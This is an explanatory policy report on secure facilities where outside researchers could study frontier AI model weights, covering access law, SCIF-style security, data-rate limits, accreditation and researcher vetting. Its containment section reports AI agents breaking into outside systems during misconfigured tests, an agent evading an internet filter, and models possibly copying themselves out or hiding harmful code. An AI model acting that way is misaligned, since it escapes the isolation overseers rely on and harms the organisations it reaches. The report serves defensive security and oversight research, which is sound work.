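The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024 the American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. Anthropic says the two institutes test its systems on an ongoing basis, and that governments contribute expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling that a company may lack.

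Government testers have some advantages over an embedded nonprofit, since they don't depend on AI companies for funding and can handle classified information about threats. But a voluntary agreement gives them no right to a particular kind of access, and a developer could refuse to renew it. Official testing also can't replace access for academics, who need to publish their methods and whose questions may have little to do with national security.

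OpenAI has allowed its weights into a guarded government facility so that scientists could use a model in their work, rather than study the model itself. In January 2025 it announced that, with Microsoft, it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would use it for research, including work on nuclear security.

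The Los Alamos case shows that a leading developer will let its weights run on a government computer if it trusts the security. But the scientists wanted a capable assistant for their own work, and the announced purpose did not require them to record activations, alter the weights or publish findings that might embarrass OpenAI. A company may see far less risk in letting customers use its model than in letting researchers look for its faults.

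### What European law can compel

The European Union can demand access that American companies otherwise grant by choice. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

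The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not name weights or activations, so a company might dispute whether it covers white-box research. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

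Article 92 gives academics no general right to study a model. It would help a researcher only if the Commission appointed her, and the evaluation would have to serve one of the two official purposes. In a different field, the EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring very large online platforms to give vetted researchers access to certain data. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, cited it as a law that treats researcher access as indispensable to holding platforms accountable. A comparable law for AI models would give an enclave's users a right to enter that the company cannot withdraw, which no contract described here provides.

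Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to testing the models themselves. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. European law recommends outside evaluators for ordinary testing without requiring them, as NPR reports, but NPR's summary omits the Commission's power to send its own evaluators.

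The code calls only for access appropriate to the risk and the method, so a company could comply without building anything like an enclave. The second exception might also matter in practice. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Before the programme began, a public comment quoted in NTIA's report had proposed the New York Federal Reserve's resident teams as a model for evaluating AI.

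In both arrangements, someone who works in the building for months learns which documents exist, whom to ask and when an answer is incomplete. The Hugging Face investigation shows why this matters, since the researchers received the fuller transcripts only on their third visit.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory. He noted that large banks get rotating teams and have decades of established practice behind them. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. His criticism applies less to an enclave, where a small team could spend three months on one question about one model.

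The difference in legal power between US bank examiners and METR matters more than the difference in headcount. Bank examiners work for a public authority, which the bank cannot dismiss. They have a legal right to inspect the bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and if it finds a serious danger, it can publish a warning but cannot order the company to stop training a model. However, METR can tell the public what it concluded, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

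Legal authority has not always made resident examiners effective. In 2009, an internal review for the New York Federal Reserve, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors often deferred too much to the banks they oversaw. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Embedded AI evaluators face the same temptation to defer to their hosts, and the pressure is greater because a host can decline to invite them back.

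## How would the facility be built, isolated and accredited?

Before a company lets outside evaluators into its building, it has to work out what they could steal or damage there. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied this question in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper's Access–Risk Matrix matches each kind of access an evaluator might receive with the security risks it creates.

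### What visitors could steal or damage

Three kinds of access in the matrix matter most for an enclave. Read access lets a researcher inspect the weights and activations, write access lets her change them or remove safety controls, and infrastructure access lets her reach the machines that run the model. A dash in the table means the matrix gives no rating.

| Risk | Read access | Write access | Infrastructure access |
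|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | High | Medium | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Medium | – | Low |
| Tampering with the model | – | High | Medium |
| Getting around its safeguards | Medium | High | Low |
| Using it to cause harm | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | High | Medium | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access that continues after the visit | – | High | High |

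A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, and a "medium" rating means that the access helps but is not the main route of attack. The ratings do not measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

Write access ranks highest overall because someone who can change a model can plant a backdoor in it or remove its safety training. Unlike a jailbreak, which lasts only for one session, a change to the weights affects everyone who later uses that copy.

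The ratings are expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts in three online workshops and individually, and they call the severity levels "merely indicative". Google supported the project, and some participants came from AI companies, which have a commercial reason to see outside access as dangerous. However, the paper recommends matching protections to specific risks rather than restricting access in general, so its conclusions show no obvious bias against outsiders.

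An enclave would change the ranking. Visitors would work on a separate copy of the example model, and if staff deleted that copy and wiped the machines after each project, no visitor's changes could reach the company's customers. Theft would then be the greater worry, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Infrastructure access would also remain dangerous, since a program hidden in the machines might survive the wipe and spy on the next visitor. This suggests that an enclave should let visitors change the model as they like but allow only staff to administer the machines.

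Visitors are only one of the threats. RAND's 2024 report on model weights lists 38 ways to steal them, including software flaws, bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. A strong defence against one kind of attack does not stop others, so the enclave needs several layers of protection.

### From the front door to the servers

The fullest public specification for such a building is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 that adapts the American rules for SCIFs to AI companies. Intelligence agencies have long used most of its physical measures. Nobody has yet reported using the full set to host visiting AI researchers, so this section describes a design based on precedent.

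The draft calls a room that may hold protected information a "Red Zone". Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also muffles speech. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and those must be sealed and shielded. Computers give off faint radio signals and draw varying amounts of power, and someone nearby may be able to reconstruct data from either. Protection against this, known as TEMPEST, includes radio shielding around the room and separate conditioning of its power supply.

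Motion detectors and door sensors alert guards, who must arrive within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Servers that run experiments overnight would presumably fall under the five-minute rule, so the guards would have to be on or near the site.

Visitors enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors with sensors that detect a second person slipping in behind the first. Only staff with the highest internal clearance may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Meeting this rule day and night takes 17,520 staff hours a year, or about ten full-time staff at 1,750 hours each. Opening for eight hours on weekdays takes 4,160 hours, or between two and three staff, but long experiments would then have to run in a locked, empty room.

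The draft bans all wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the Red Zone, including phones, smart watches and laptops. Staff must also remove or disable the wireless parts of any equipment installed there. Guards can't rely on appearance to spot a suspicious device. RAND cites a USB cable, sold for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The safest policy is for the enclave to supply everything a visitor uses, including cables and keyboards.

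Inside, the researcher would sit at a terminal like those in statistical research centres, but with no usable ports. The terminal would connect by cable to servers elsewhere in the building.

Those servers should be on an isolated network with two parts. In the SL5 draft, the inner part is the weight enclave mentioned earlier, which also holds the machines used for interpretability research. It runs only code that staff have tested and signed, which greatly affects experiments. The outer part supports other work, such as analysing results, and also has no internet connection.

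A company may link the outer networks of several buildings, but only through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It must carry the weights between buildings on encrypted drives. An enclave with its own copy of the model in one building would avoid most of this difficulty.

Incoming files are also a risk, because a researcher's code or test data could carry an attack. The draft requires incoming data to wait in a separate staging area until software has screened it, with people reviewing anything suspicious. But even the best available screening cannot reliably stop a sophisticated attacker, according to the draft.

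Each visitor's account should work only from terminals inside the building, so that a thief who stole the login details would still have to get through the mantrap. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from August 2025 in which attackers stole the digital tokens that let a chatbot called Drift connect to companies' customer records, and used them to copy large amounts of data. The companies had trusted the chatbot, and the tokens were enough to get in remotely.

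RAND recommends that people and software watch for unusual activity. At its higher security levels, it also recommends that hardware protect the activity logs from alteration. But a detailed log also shows what a researcher is looking for and what she has found. If the company could read the log live, it would learn of a damaging result before she had written it up. An independent operator could keep the logs and give the company only what it needs to investigate a suspected theft.

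### How fast should data be able to leave?

The last layer limits how quickly data can leave. If a file has *S* bytes and the connection carries *R* bits per second, copying it takes

*T* = 8*S* / *R* seconds.

The example model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them would take about 185 days at 1 megabit per second and about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network. The table compares copying times for the weights, the lie-detecting probe and the recorded activations from the visit described earlier, and adds a much slower connection.

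| File | 50 kilobits per second | 1 megabit per second | 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (120 kilobytes) | 19 seconds | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| Recorded activations (12 gigabytes) | 22 days | 27 hours | 96 seconds |
| Weights (2 terabytes) | 10 years | 185 days | 4.4 hours |

The researcher would hardly notice the wait for her probe over a 50-kilobit-per-second connection, which is slower than an old dial-up modem. A thief would need a decade to copy the weights over it, or about two and a half years if he first compressed them to a quarter of their size. Copying the compressed weights over the 1-megabit connection would take him 46 days.

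The SL5 draft requires hardware to enforce the limit, so it still holds if an attacker takes over the software. The draft doesn't specify what the limit should be, because that depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take. The method works only if the results that need to leave are much smaller than the weights.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The concern about legitimate use is stronger for a commercial service, which has to send answers to customers constantly. An enclave needs to release only a few files per project, so it could accept a much lower limit. It could also cap the total amount of data released per project. With a cap of 1 gigabyte, for example, 2,000 dishonest visitors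 would have to work together to remove an uncompressed copy of the model.

It is better to keep the terminals in the same guarded building as the servers and to limit the data rate only for what leaves the building. If the terminals were in another city, the limit would have to be high enough to let through a live picture of the screen. That can easily use 5 megabits per second, and at that speed the weights could leave in 37 days.

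A limit on speed does not protect techniques and design know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate scale of five security levels for these.

### How secure is secure enough?

Each of RAND's security levels includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the attackers each level is meant to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Precautions that are common at technology companies |
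| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Multi-factor login and mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies of the weights, used only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

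A visiting researcher is a kind of insider, and SL2 does not cover insiders, so an enclave would need at least SL3. Whether it should go higher depends on how well the company protects its other copies of the same weights, because a thief will look for the weakest copy. Much of the extra money spent on an SL5 enclave would be wasted if the company's own servers stayed at SL3, but an enclave weaker than those servers would become the obvious target.

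Companies rarely say which level they have reached. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, gave an informal estimate in a May 2025 talk. She put most leading AI developers between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well below (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). Companies may have improved since then, but by her estimate a well-run SL3 enclave would not have been the weak point at most of them.

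In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology then available, and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed an SL5 building for running finished models, and claimed that companies could build it with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, some of them connected by data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. Engineers would also use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as intended.

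The design achieves this by giving up flexibility. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as constraints, and recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. It also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so the claim that companies could build one today is untested in practice. An enclave could operate with limited connectivity, but fixed software would seriously hinder researchers who want to run new experiments. RAND's design is therefore a better model for an enclave's building and connections than for how researchers would work inside it.

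### Accrediting a SCIF

A company that lends its weights to an enclave will want someone competent to confirm that the enclave is secure. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has a well-established procedure for confirming this for SCIFs. ODNI's 2010 directive *ICD 705* sets common security requirements for all intelligence agencies' SCIFs.

According to Adamo Security, which sells services for such rooms, a contractor first needs a US government body to sponsor it, normally the one that has given it a classified contract. The contractor then gets an accrediting official, who decides whether the room passes.

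Much of the work comes before construction. In *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a presentation from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME), the planning team first assesses the risks and begins a construction security plan. It then completes checklists for the building and for TEMPEST, and gets the concept approved before inviting bids from builders. According to an earlier SAME presentation (2024), a government TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans and has the final say on any shielding.

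A site security manager is responsible for security requirements during the project. NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's construction command, has the manager submit the security plan, the checklists and any requests for exemptions to the accrediting official. The main form, ODNI's *SCIF Fixed Facility Checklist V1.5*, is 21 pages long and covers doors, alarms, telephones, soundproofing, computers and the destruction of classified material.

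The accrediting official or a delegate then inspects the finished room. Under ODNI's *ICS 705-02*, the official also reviews the operating procedures and emergency plans. The accreditation records the date it takes effect and any standard that the room exceeds or fails to meet. Since March 2022 it has also had to include any expiry date, according to Adamo Security's *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*.

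US intelligence agencies are supposed to accept one another's accreditation of secure rooms. Under ODNI's *ICD 705*, a SCIF accredited without exemptions is available to other agencies. The 2010 version of the accreditation standard, ODNI's *ICS 705-2*, required agencies sharing a room to accept its current accreditation, and normally made a newcomer pay for any alterations it needed. A similar rule for enclaves would let a room that had satisfied one AI company host another company's model without repeating the accreditation.

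An AI enclave, however, would struggle to use this route. Unless the government classifies a model, its weights are a trade secret and not intelligence information, so their value alone does not entitle the company to a sponsor. If a university lent its SCIF, as Volkov and colleagues suggested, the agency that sponsors the room would have a say in who used it and for what. The rule on recognition covers only US intelligence agencies, so an AI company or a foreign government would not have to accept the room as secure.

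The SL5 draft avoids the need for a sponsor by letting a company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building. It lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Self-certification may be enough if a company keeps its own weights in its own building, since the company bears much of the loss from a theft. But a theft could also harm the public, and another company asked to send its weights there would have little reason to rely on a competitor's certification.

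### Accrediting a UK data processor

Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 is a different precedent. It lets public bodies share de-identified data for research through organisations that the UK Statistics Authority has accredited as "processors". Some prepare the data, some give researchers access to it, and some do both.

An organisation first states which of these functions it wants to perform, then submits evidence that it meets published criteria for security and capability (the skills and procedures to handle research data properly). Assessors examine the evidence, and the Research Accreditation Panel, which includes independent members, considers the case. Accreditation normally lasts five years, with annual reviews, and the Authority publishes a register of accredited organisations.

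Any public body covered by the research provisions of the Act can rely on the accreditation, so a processor does not need a separate inspection for each body. But the Act permits sharing without requiring it, so a department can still refuse to provide its data. Similarly, accrediting an enclave would remove one of a company's reasons for refusing to supply a model, but the company could still refuse.

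The British system suits a research enclave better in some ways, because it requires no classified contract, examines the organisation as well as the building, and publishes its criteria. But it was designed for personal records, and its assessors do not routinely test whether a building could protect a 2-terabyte file from a hostile state. It also has a possible conflict of interest, because ONS runs the Secure Research Service and is the executive office of the Authority that accredits it. An AI enclave would need an assessor who worked for neither the operator nor the company.

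No comparable scheme exists yet for AI. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations. Assessors could draw on it, but it is not a scheme for accrediting buildings. A workable arrangement might combine the physical standards for SCIFs, Britain's published criteria and annual reviews, and the dual approval used for Huawei's centre, with an independent body taking the government's role.

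### Cost and time

Nobody has built an enclave to this specification, so its cost is unknown. The staffing rule alone would probably make it expensive to run, and shielding, guards and specialised hardware would add to the cost.

The time required is slightly clearer. The SL5 draft focuses on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as construction and buying secure chips. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They could do so only if they had made these preparations first.

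An existing room is much quicker to bring back into use. Adamo Security's *The ICD 705 de-accreditation process and how the facility can be re-accredited* gives an average of two months to re-accredit a SCIF, and says it can take only days. That estimate comes from a vendor, and the actual time depends on the accrediting official's workload and whether the room has changed. Even so, it suggests that borrowing a dormant SCIF would be the fastest way to run a trial, provided a government sponsor agreed.

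### Keeping the model in

The enclave also has to prevent the model from reaching the outside world. Hurel and colleagues distinguish attacks by people, accidents, and misbehaviour by the model, but concentrate on the first two. The SL5 draft treats a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. It notes that defences against hostile states cover much of this risk, but leaves measures aimed specifically at the model to later versions.

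Incidents in 2026 showed that isolation can fail in practice. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests that staff had set up incorrectly. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a supposedly isolated test. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

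In each of these cases, the computers had some route to the internet that a mistake or a weak filter left open. None involved a model crossing a true air gap, where there is no cable or wireless link to the outside. The cases support building isolation into the hardware, so that a wrong setting can't connect the computers to the internet.

Research in an enclave could be riskier than ordinary testing because a researcher may remove the example model's safety training, give it hacking tools to measure what it can do, or look for conditions in which it works against its users. If the test needs websites or company networks, staff should build imitations inside the enclave. Before each run, they should try to connect to systems outside the enclave from the machine the model will use. The SL5 draft already includes regular tests that try to smuggle data out, and covering the model's own tools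 in those tests would be a small addition.

An air gap doesn't stop people from carrying files out. A harmful program of 100 kilobytes would pass the limit of 50 kilobits per second in 16 seconds, and the model might have hidden it in code that the researcher believes is her own. The limit on outgoing data can stop the model from copying all of itself out, but people have to check what the small files contain.

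Thiergart doubts that any containment would indefinitely hold a system far more intelligent than people, and sees containment as a way to gain time. For the models that researchers are likely to study in the near future, the 2026 incidents suggest a more ordinary danger, that someone believes a machine is isolated when nobody has checked.

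## Who may work inside, and how are they vetted?

An enclave has to choose its visitors carefully because they will remember what they saw, even if guards stop them from carrying off a 2-terabyte file. No AI enclave has published admission rules, but three existing systems could supply them: statistical offices accredit researchers, governments grant security clearances, and companies check visitors and bind them by contract.

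Hurel and colleagues recommend screening staff to prevent model theft, non-compete clauses to stop someone from using what she learned to build a similar model, vetting outside evaluators to prevent harmful use, and security training to prevent accidental exposure. No single check covers all four risks. For example, a background investigation might reveal that an applicant owes money to a foreign official, but it would not show whether she tends to leave her notes in public places.

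### Research accreditation

To become Accredited Researchers in the UK, applicants need a degree with a significant proportion of maths or statistics, or at least three years' experience of quantitative research. They must also complete a Safe Researcher course, sign a declaration, and agree to appear on a public list and publish the results of their accredited projects. These criteria come from the UK Statistics Authority's *DEA Provisional Accredited Researcher Application Guidance v1.1* (2021). To renew their accreditation, researchers must pass the course's assessment again, according to the Office for National Statistics.

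The process takes about three to five weeks, according to *Researcher approvals and training*, a guide for applicants to the Researcher Access Service. Applicants who do not meet the requirement for qualifications or experience can apply for provisional accreditation and work under a fully accredited member of their team.

The five criteria do not mention nationality, debts, criminal record or foreign contacts. They test whether a researcher is competent and has promised to follow the rules, so they protect well against careless mistakes but very little against a spy. The duty to publish would be valuable in an enclave, because a company could not easily ask a visitor to keep quiet about a finding that her accreditation required her to report. The public list lets anyone look for conflicts of interest, but a hostile intelligence agency could also use it to choose whom to approach.

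The US Census Bureau investigates applicants more thoroughly before granting Special Sworn Status. Applicants first supply fingerprints and a notarised document and complete online training. They then give details of their past homes, foreign travel, education, jobs and references, and attend an interview. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which also investigates people for security clearances, carries out the final review. The Census Bureau says the wait is usually three to four months and that foreign nationals should expect a longer one.

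Researchers must take the lifetime oath, complete security training every year before they can enter the room, and report any change of employer, citizenship or visa to the FSRDC administrator.

FSRDC's *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) confirm that foreign nationals can work in the American centres. But every applicant must have a US-based affiliation and have lived in the United States for 36 of the past 60 months. Even a US citizen who had just spent three years at Oxford would have to wait another three years to qualify. The Census Bureau also suspends the status of anyone who works abroad for three months or more.

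### Government security clearance

A government agency or an approved contractor must sponsor anyone who applies for an American security clearance and show that the applicant needs access to classified information. She then completes a long questionnaire about her relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview her and people who know her. Officials judge the results against 13 guidelines, which include foreign influence and financial trouble. Access to the intelligence material kept in a SCIF requires further approval, and some agencies add a polygraph test.

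Britain has several levels of vetting. The Security Check covers criminal, credit and security service records. Developed Vetting, the level required at the Huawei centre, adds a detailed review of the applicant's finances and long interviews with her and her referees.

Waiting times for clearance depend heavily on the backlog. A Security Check often takes several weeks, Developed Vetting at the Huawei centre takes about six months, and an American Top Secret clearance can take most of a year.

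American rules reserve clearances for US citizens. A foreigner with rare and urgently needed skills can receive a Limited Access Authorization, but it goes no higher than Secret and does not cover intelligence material. Britain can clear foreigners, but it normally expects five years' residence for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. It also reserves many intelligence posts for British citizens.

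Clearance is the best of the three systems at finding people whom a foreign state could bribe or blackmail, because only a government can search intelligence records. But it doesn't catch everyone who will leak. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied files from the National Security Agency. Clearance also does little to prevent leaks to a competitor, since an applicant can be loyal to her country and still take a job at a rival AI company.

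It would be difficult to find a government sponsor for an enclave's visitors, or for the room itself, unless the weights were classified. *Frontier AI Auditing* says security clearances may be needed only for audits at its highest level of assurance, which might one day help verify agreements between the United States and China.

### Private contracts

A company can usually confirm a visitor's identity, education, employment and criminal record within days or weeks. It cannot search intelligence records, so it has to rely more on the visitor's promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists safeguards such as confidentiality agreements, liability for breaches and professional sanctions against auditors who mishandle information.

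Liability is a weak deterrent for students because none could repay the cost of training a leading model. A contract with a student's university would let the company sue an institution with more money, but the university's lawyers might take months to agree to it.

A contract can also limit a visitor's work for competitors, as companies proposed in the autumn 2026 talks on embedded evaluators. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop a person from working for a competitor. A company there would have to rely mainly on confidentiality terms and trade-secret law, which let a former visitor work for a competitor but forbid her to use the company's secrets.

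Criminal law adds some deterrence. In a case Hurel and colleagues cite, the US Department of Justice charged a former Google employee with economic espionage in 2025, accusing him of stealing information about the hardware and software Google uses to train AI. If the charges are right, ordinary hiring checks and an employment contract did not stop him.

Companies have also begun to vet people who want to use risky model abilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, checks cybersecurity researchers before giving them models that refuse fewer requests. Hurel and colleagues note that the programme does not cover other kinds of testing.

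No study has compared the three systems for AI research, so the table gives a judgement based on what each one checks.

| Risk | Research accreditation | Government clearance | Private contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft for a state | Weak in the UK; better at the Census Bureau, which investigates applicants | Strongest, because investigators examine foreign ties and finances | Weak, because a company cannot search intelligence records |
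| Leak to a competitor | Weak, because it places few limits on future jobs | Weak | Strongest, if a court will enforce the terms |
| Careless handling | Strongest, because researchers train and requalify | Moderate | Depends on whether the contract requires training |
| Misuse of dangerous findings | Moderate, through project review | Moderate, because checks may reveal criminal or extremist links | Moderate, through rules on disclosure |

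Dangerous findings need their own rule, because an honest researcher could cause harm by publishing too much. Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to report a dangerous capability to the developer within a set number of hours. They pair this with legal protection for good-faith research, so that evaluators who report a finding do not risk being sued for the work that led to it.

### Clean teams and what people remember

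*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that AI audits borrow clean teams and clean rooms from company mergers, where people's memory of confidential information poses a similar problem. Companies that plan to merge may need to compare prices before the deal is final, but if it collapses, a sales manager who has seen the other company's prices cannot forget them. The companies therefore give the figures to a clean team, whose members take no part in decisions that the information could distort. The team analyses the data in a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space.

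Suppose a university group of four wants to study the example model. One member enters the enclave and sees how the model's layers fit together. The other three help design the experiments but see only results that a reviewer has cleared. One of these three advises a rival AI company, which would be a good reason to keep him out of the enclave, but he could still work on the project. For an agreed period, the member who went inside does not advise rivals or help design competing models.

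Admitting only one member of a research group slows research down. If the researcher inside gets a strange result, she cannot ask her supervisor about it until someone has cleared it for release. She may also make a mistake that nobody outside can spot. Admitting two members would help, but one more person would then know the company's secrets.

Clean teams limit how many people know a secret and which decisions those people can influence, but members still remember what they learned. If the researcher later joined a rival that adopted a similar technique, it would be hard to prove whether she had passed it on or her new colleagues had invented it independently.

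The company can reduce this risk by telling visitors only what they need to know. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of helping someone build a similar model as high for access to training data and methods, and medium for read access to a model's internals. This suggests that a company could let a visitor record activations while withholding the details of how it trained the model. But the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game may have succeeded because they had access to the training data, so withholding it could weaken the investigation while protecting the company's know-how.

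### Conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest can bias a visitor's findings even if she keeps every secret. Many AI experts hold shares in AI companies, and excluding them all could leave too few qualified people. As a compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company she audits and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. If a long period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

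These rules would be harder to apply to a student than to an established professor. The student probably owns no shares, but she may hope for a job at the company whose model she is studying, or at its main competitor. An enclave could ask visitors to declare job applications and offers as well as investments. Banning them from the industry for two years after a visit would protect the company's secrets better, but few people starting their careers would accept it.

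### One student, three routes

Suppose a Brazilian student begins a doctorate in computer science at an American university in September 2026. She has never lived in the United States before and wants to test a lie detector on the example model.

Under the Census Bureau's rules, she would first meet the residence requirement in September 2029. Even if her project were already approved, a background investigation of at least four months would keep her out until January 2030. The United States now admits students for no more than four years at a time, according to AIP's *The Week of July 20, 2026* (2026), so her visa might run out in September 2030. She would then have at most eight months in the room, unless an immigration officer extended her stay.

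Someone at a British university can become an Accredited Researcher within about five weeks of applying if they have finished the training and their first degree included enough maths. They still need approval for their project.

A doctoral student who is a foreign citizen could not get an American security clearance and would be very unlikely to get a Limited Access Authorization. In Britain, if she arrived in September 2026, she would normally have to wait until 2031 for a Security Check and 2036 for Developed Vetting. Her doctorate would probably end before either date.

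Under a private contract, a researcher could start work inside the enclave within weeks if the company wanted her there. The company would check her background and ask about her supervisor's consulting work, and it might need legal advice on export rules before showing her some technical details. It could also reject her without giving a reason, and she could not appeal.

### Fairness to foreigners and academics

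If an enclave required an American security clearance, it would exclude almost every foreign researcher. Many American academics would also stay away, because they have no sponsor or don't want investigators to question their friends. Restrictions on non-citizens have already affected researchers at NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models. In February 2026, NIST limited non-citizen researchers to three years, including time they had already spent there, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). Some had to look for new laboratories or countries.

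NIST said the changes were partly meant to reduce risk to the nation, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), a local news outlet. The concern is reasonable, because states are among the actors most likely to steal a valuable model. But AI companies employ many foreign nationals themselves, so keeping foreign visitors out of an enclave would add little protection if foreign staff had easier access to the same weights elsewhere. Examining a person's ties is also more precise than examining their nationality. Boulder Reporting Lab reports that NIST does this in part, using a 2025 risk matrix that covers affiliations with universities and military bodies in countries such as China and Russia.

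The main remedy is tiered approval, which matches the checks to what each visitor will be able to do. Hurel and colleagues recommend basing access on clearance or the scope of the evaluation, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for tiered certificates for auditors, with endorsements for specialised work. An enclave could let accredited researchers submit code from outside, let those who also pass a background check work inside under escort, and require clearance only for projects that involve classified threats. The Brazilian student could do her experiment at the second tier. The room's limit on outgoing data would protect the weights equally well from her and from a cleared visitor.

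### Can a company reject its critics?

A company that rejects a critic can cite security as the reason. Outsiders would find this hard to disprove, because security decisions are usually confidential.

In Britain's system for research data, three members of the Research Accreditation Panel, at least one of them independent, consider each project, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*. An enclave could use a similar panel to judge applicants. The AI company could object to an applicant because of a conflict of interest or a specific security concern, and the panel would decide whether the objection was justified. Panel members would have to declare any ties to AI companies, and the field is so small that it might be difficult to find enough people without them.

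Rejected applicants also need a way to appeal, because even a good check rejects many honest people when thieves are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 applicants plans to steal the model. A check that catches 80 per cent of thieves and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest applicants would turn away about 50 honest researchers among those 1,000.

Clearance systems already offer some appeal rights. Americans who are refused a clearance normally receive written reasons and can challenge them. In Britain, existing staff and contractors can appeal to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, but new recruits cannot. An enclave that copied the British rule would leave most applicants without an appeal, since they would be newcomers. It could instead let a reviewer with access to the confidential evidence check whether a refusal was reasonable.

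A company that strongly objected to a visitor the panel had approved could still withdraw from the enclave, unless a law or contract required it to stay.

### Waiting longer than the model lasts

If a company replaces the example model after six months, slow vetting can make an approved visit pointless. British accreditation would leave nearly five months for research. The Census Bureau approves the project first and then the person, which together could take more than six months. Developed Vetting would take the full six months.

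A standing pool of approved researchers would remove most of this delay, because only each project would still need review. Only about a third of Britain's accredited researchers are active at any time. At that rate, an enclave would need a pool of about 60 people to keep 20 at work.

British accreditation is the easiest basis for such a pool because it does not depend on having a project, whereas American rules forbid contractors to request clearances just to build a reserve of cleared staff. If an urgent project needs a specialist from outside the pool, an enclave could let her start work under escort while her background investigation continues, as the Huawei centre did with its recruits.

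## What computers and software does the work need?

Researchers can do little in an enclave unless its computers can run the model. Large models run on accelerators, which are processors built for the matrix multiplications that make up an AI model. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Memory is the first constraint, because the weights have to stay in the accelerators' own memory while the model runs. The largest models don't fit on one accelerator, so they run on many at once.

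### How many accelerators?

Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows chip prices. The example model's weights take up 2 terabytes, so loading them takes at least 11 B200s (2,000 ÷ 192 = 10.4). The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so seven would be enough.
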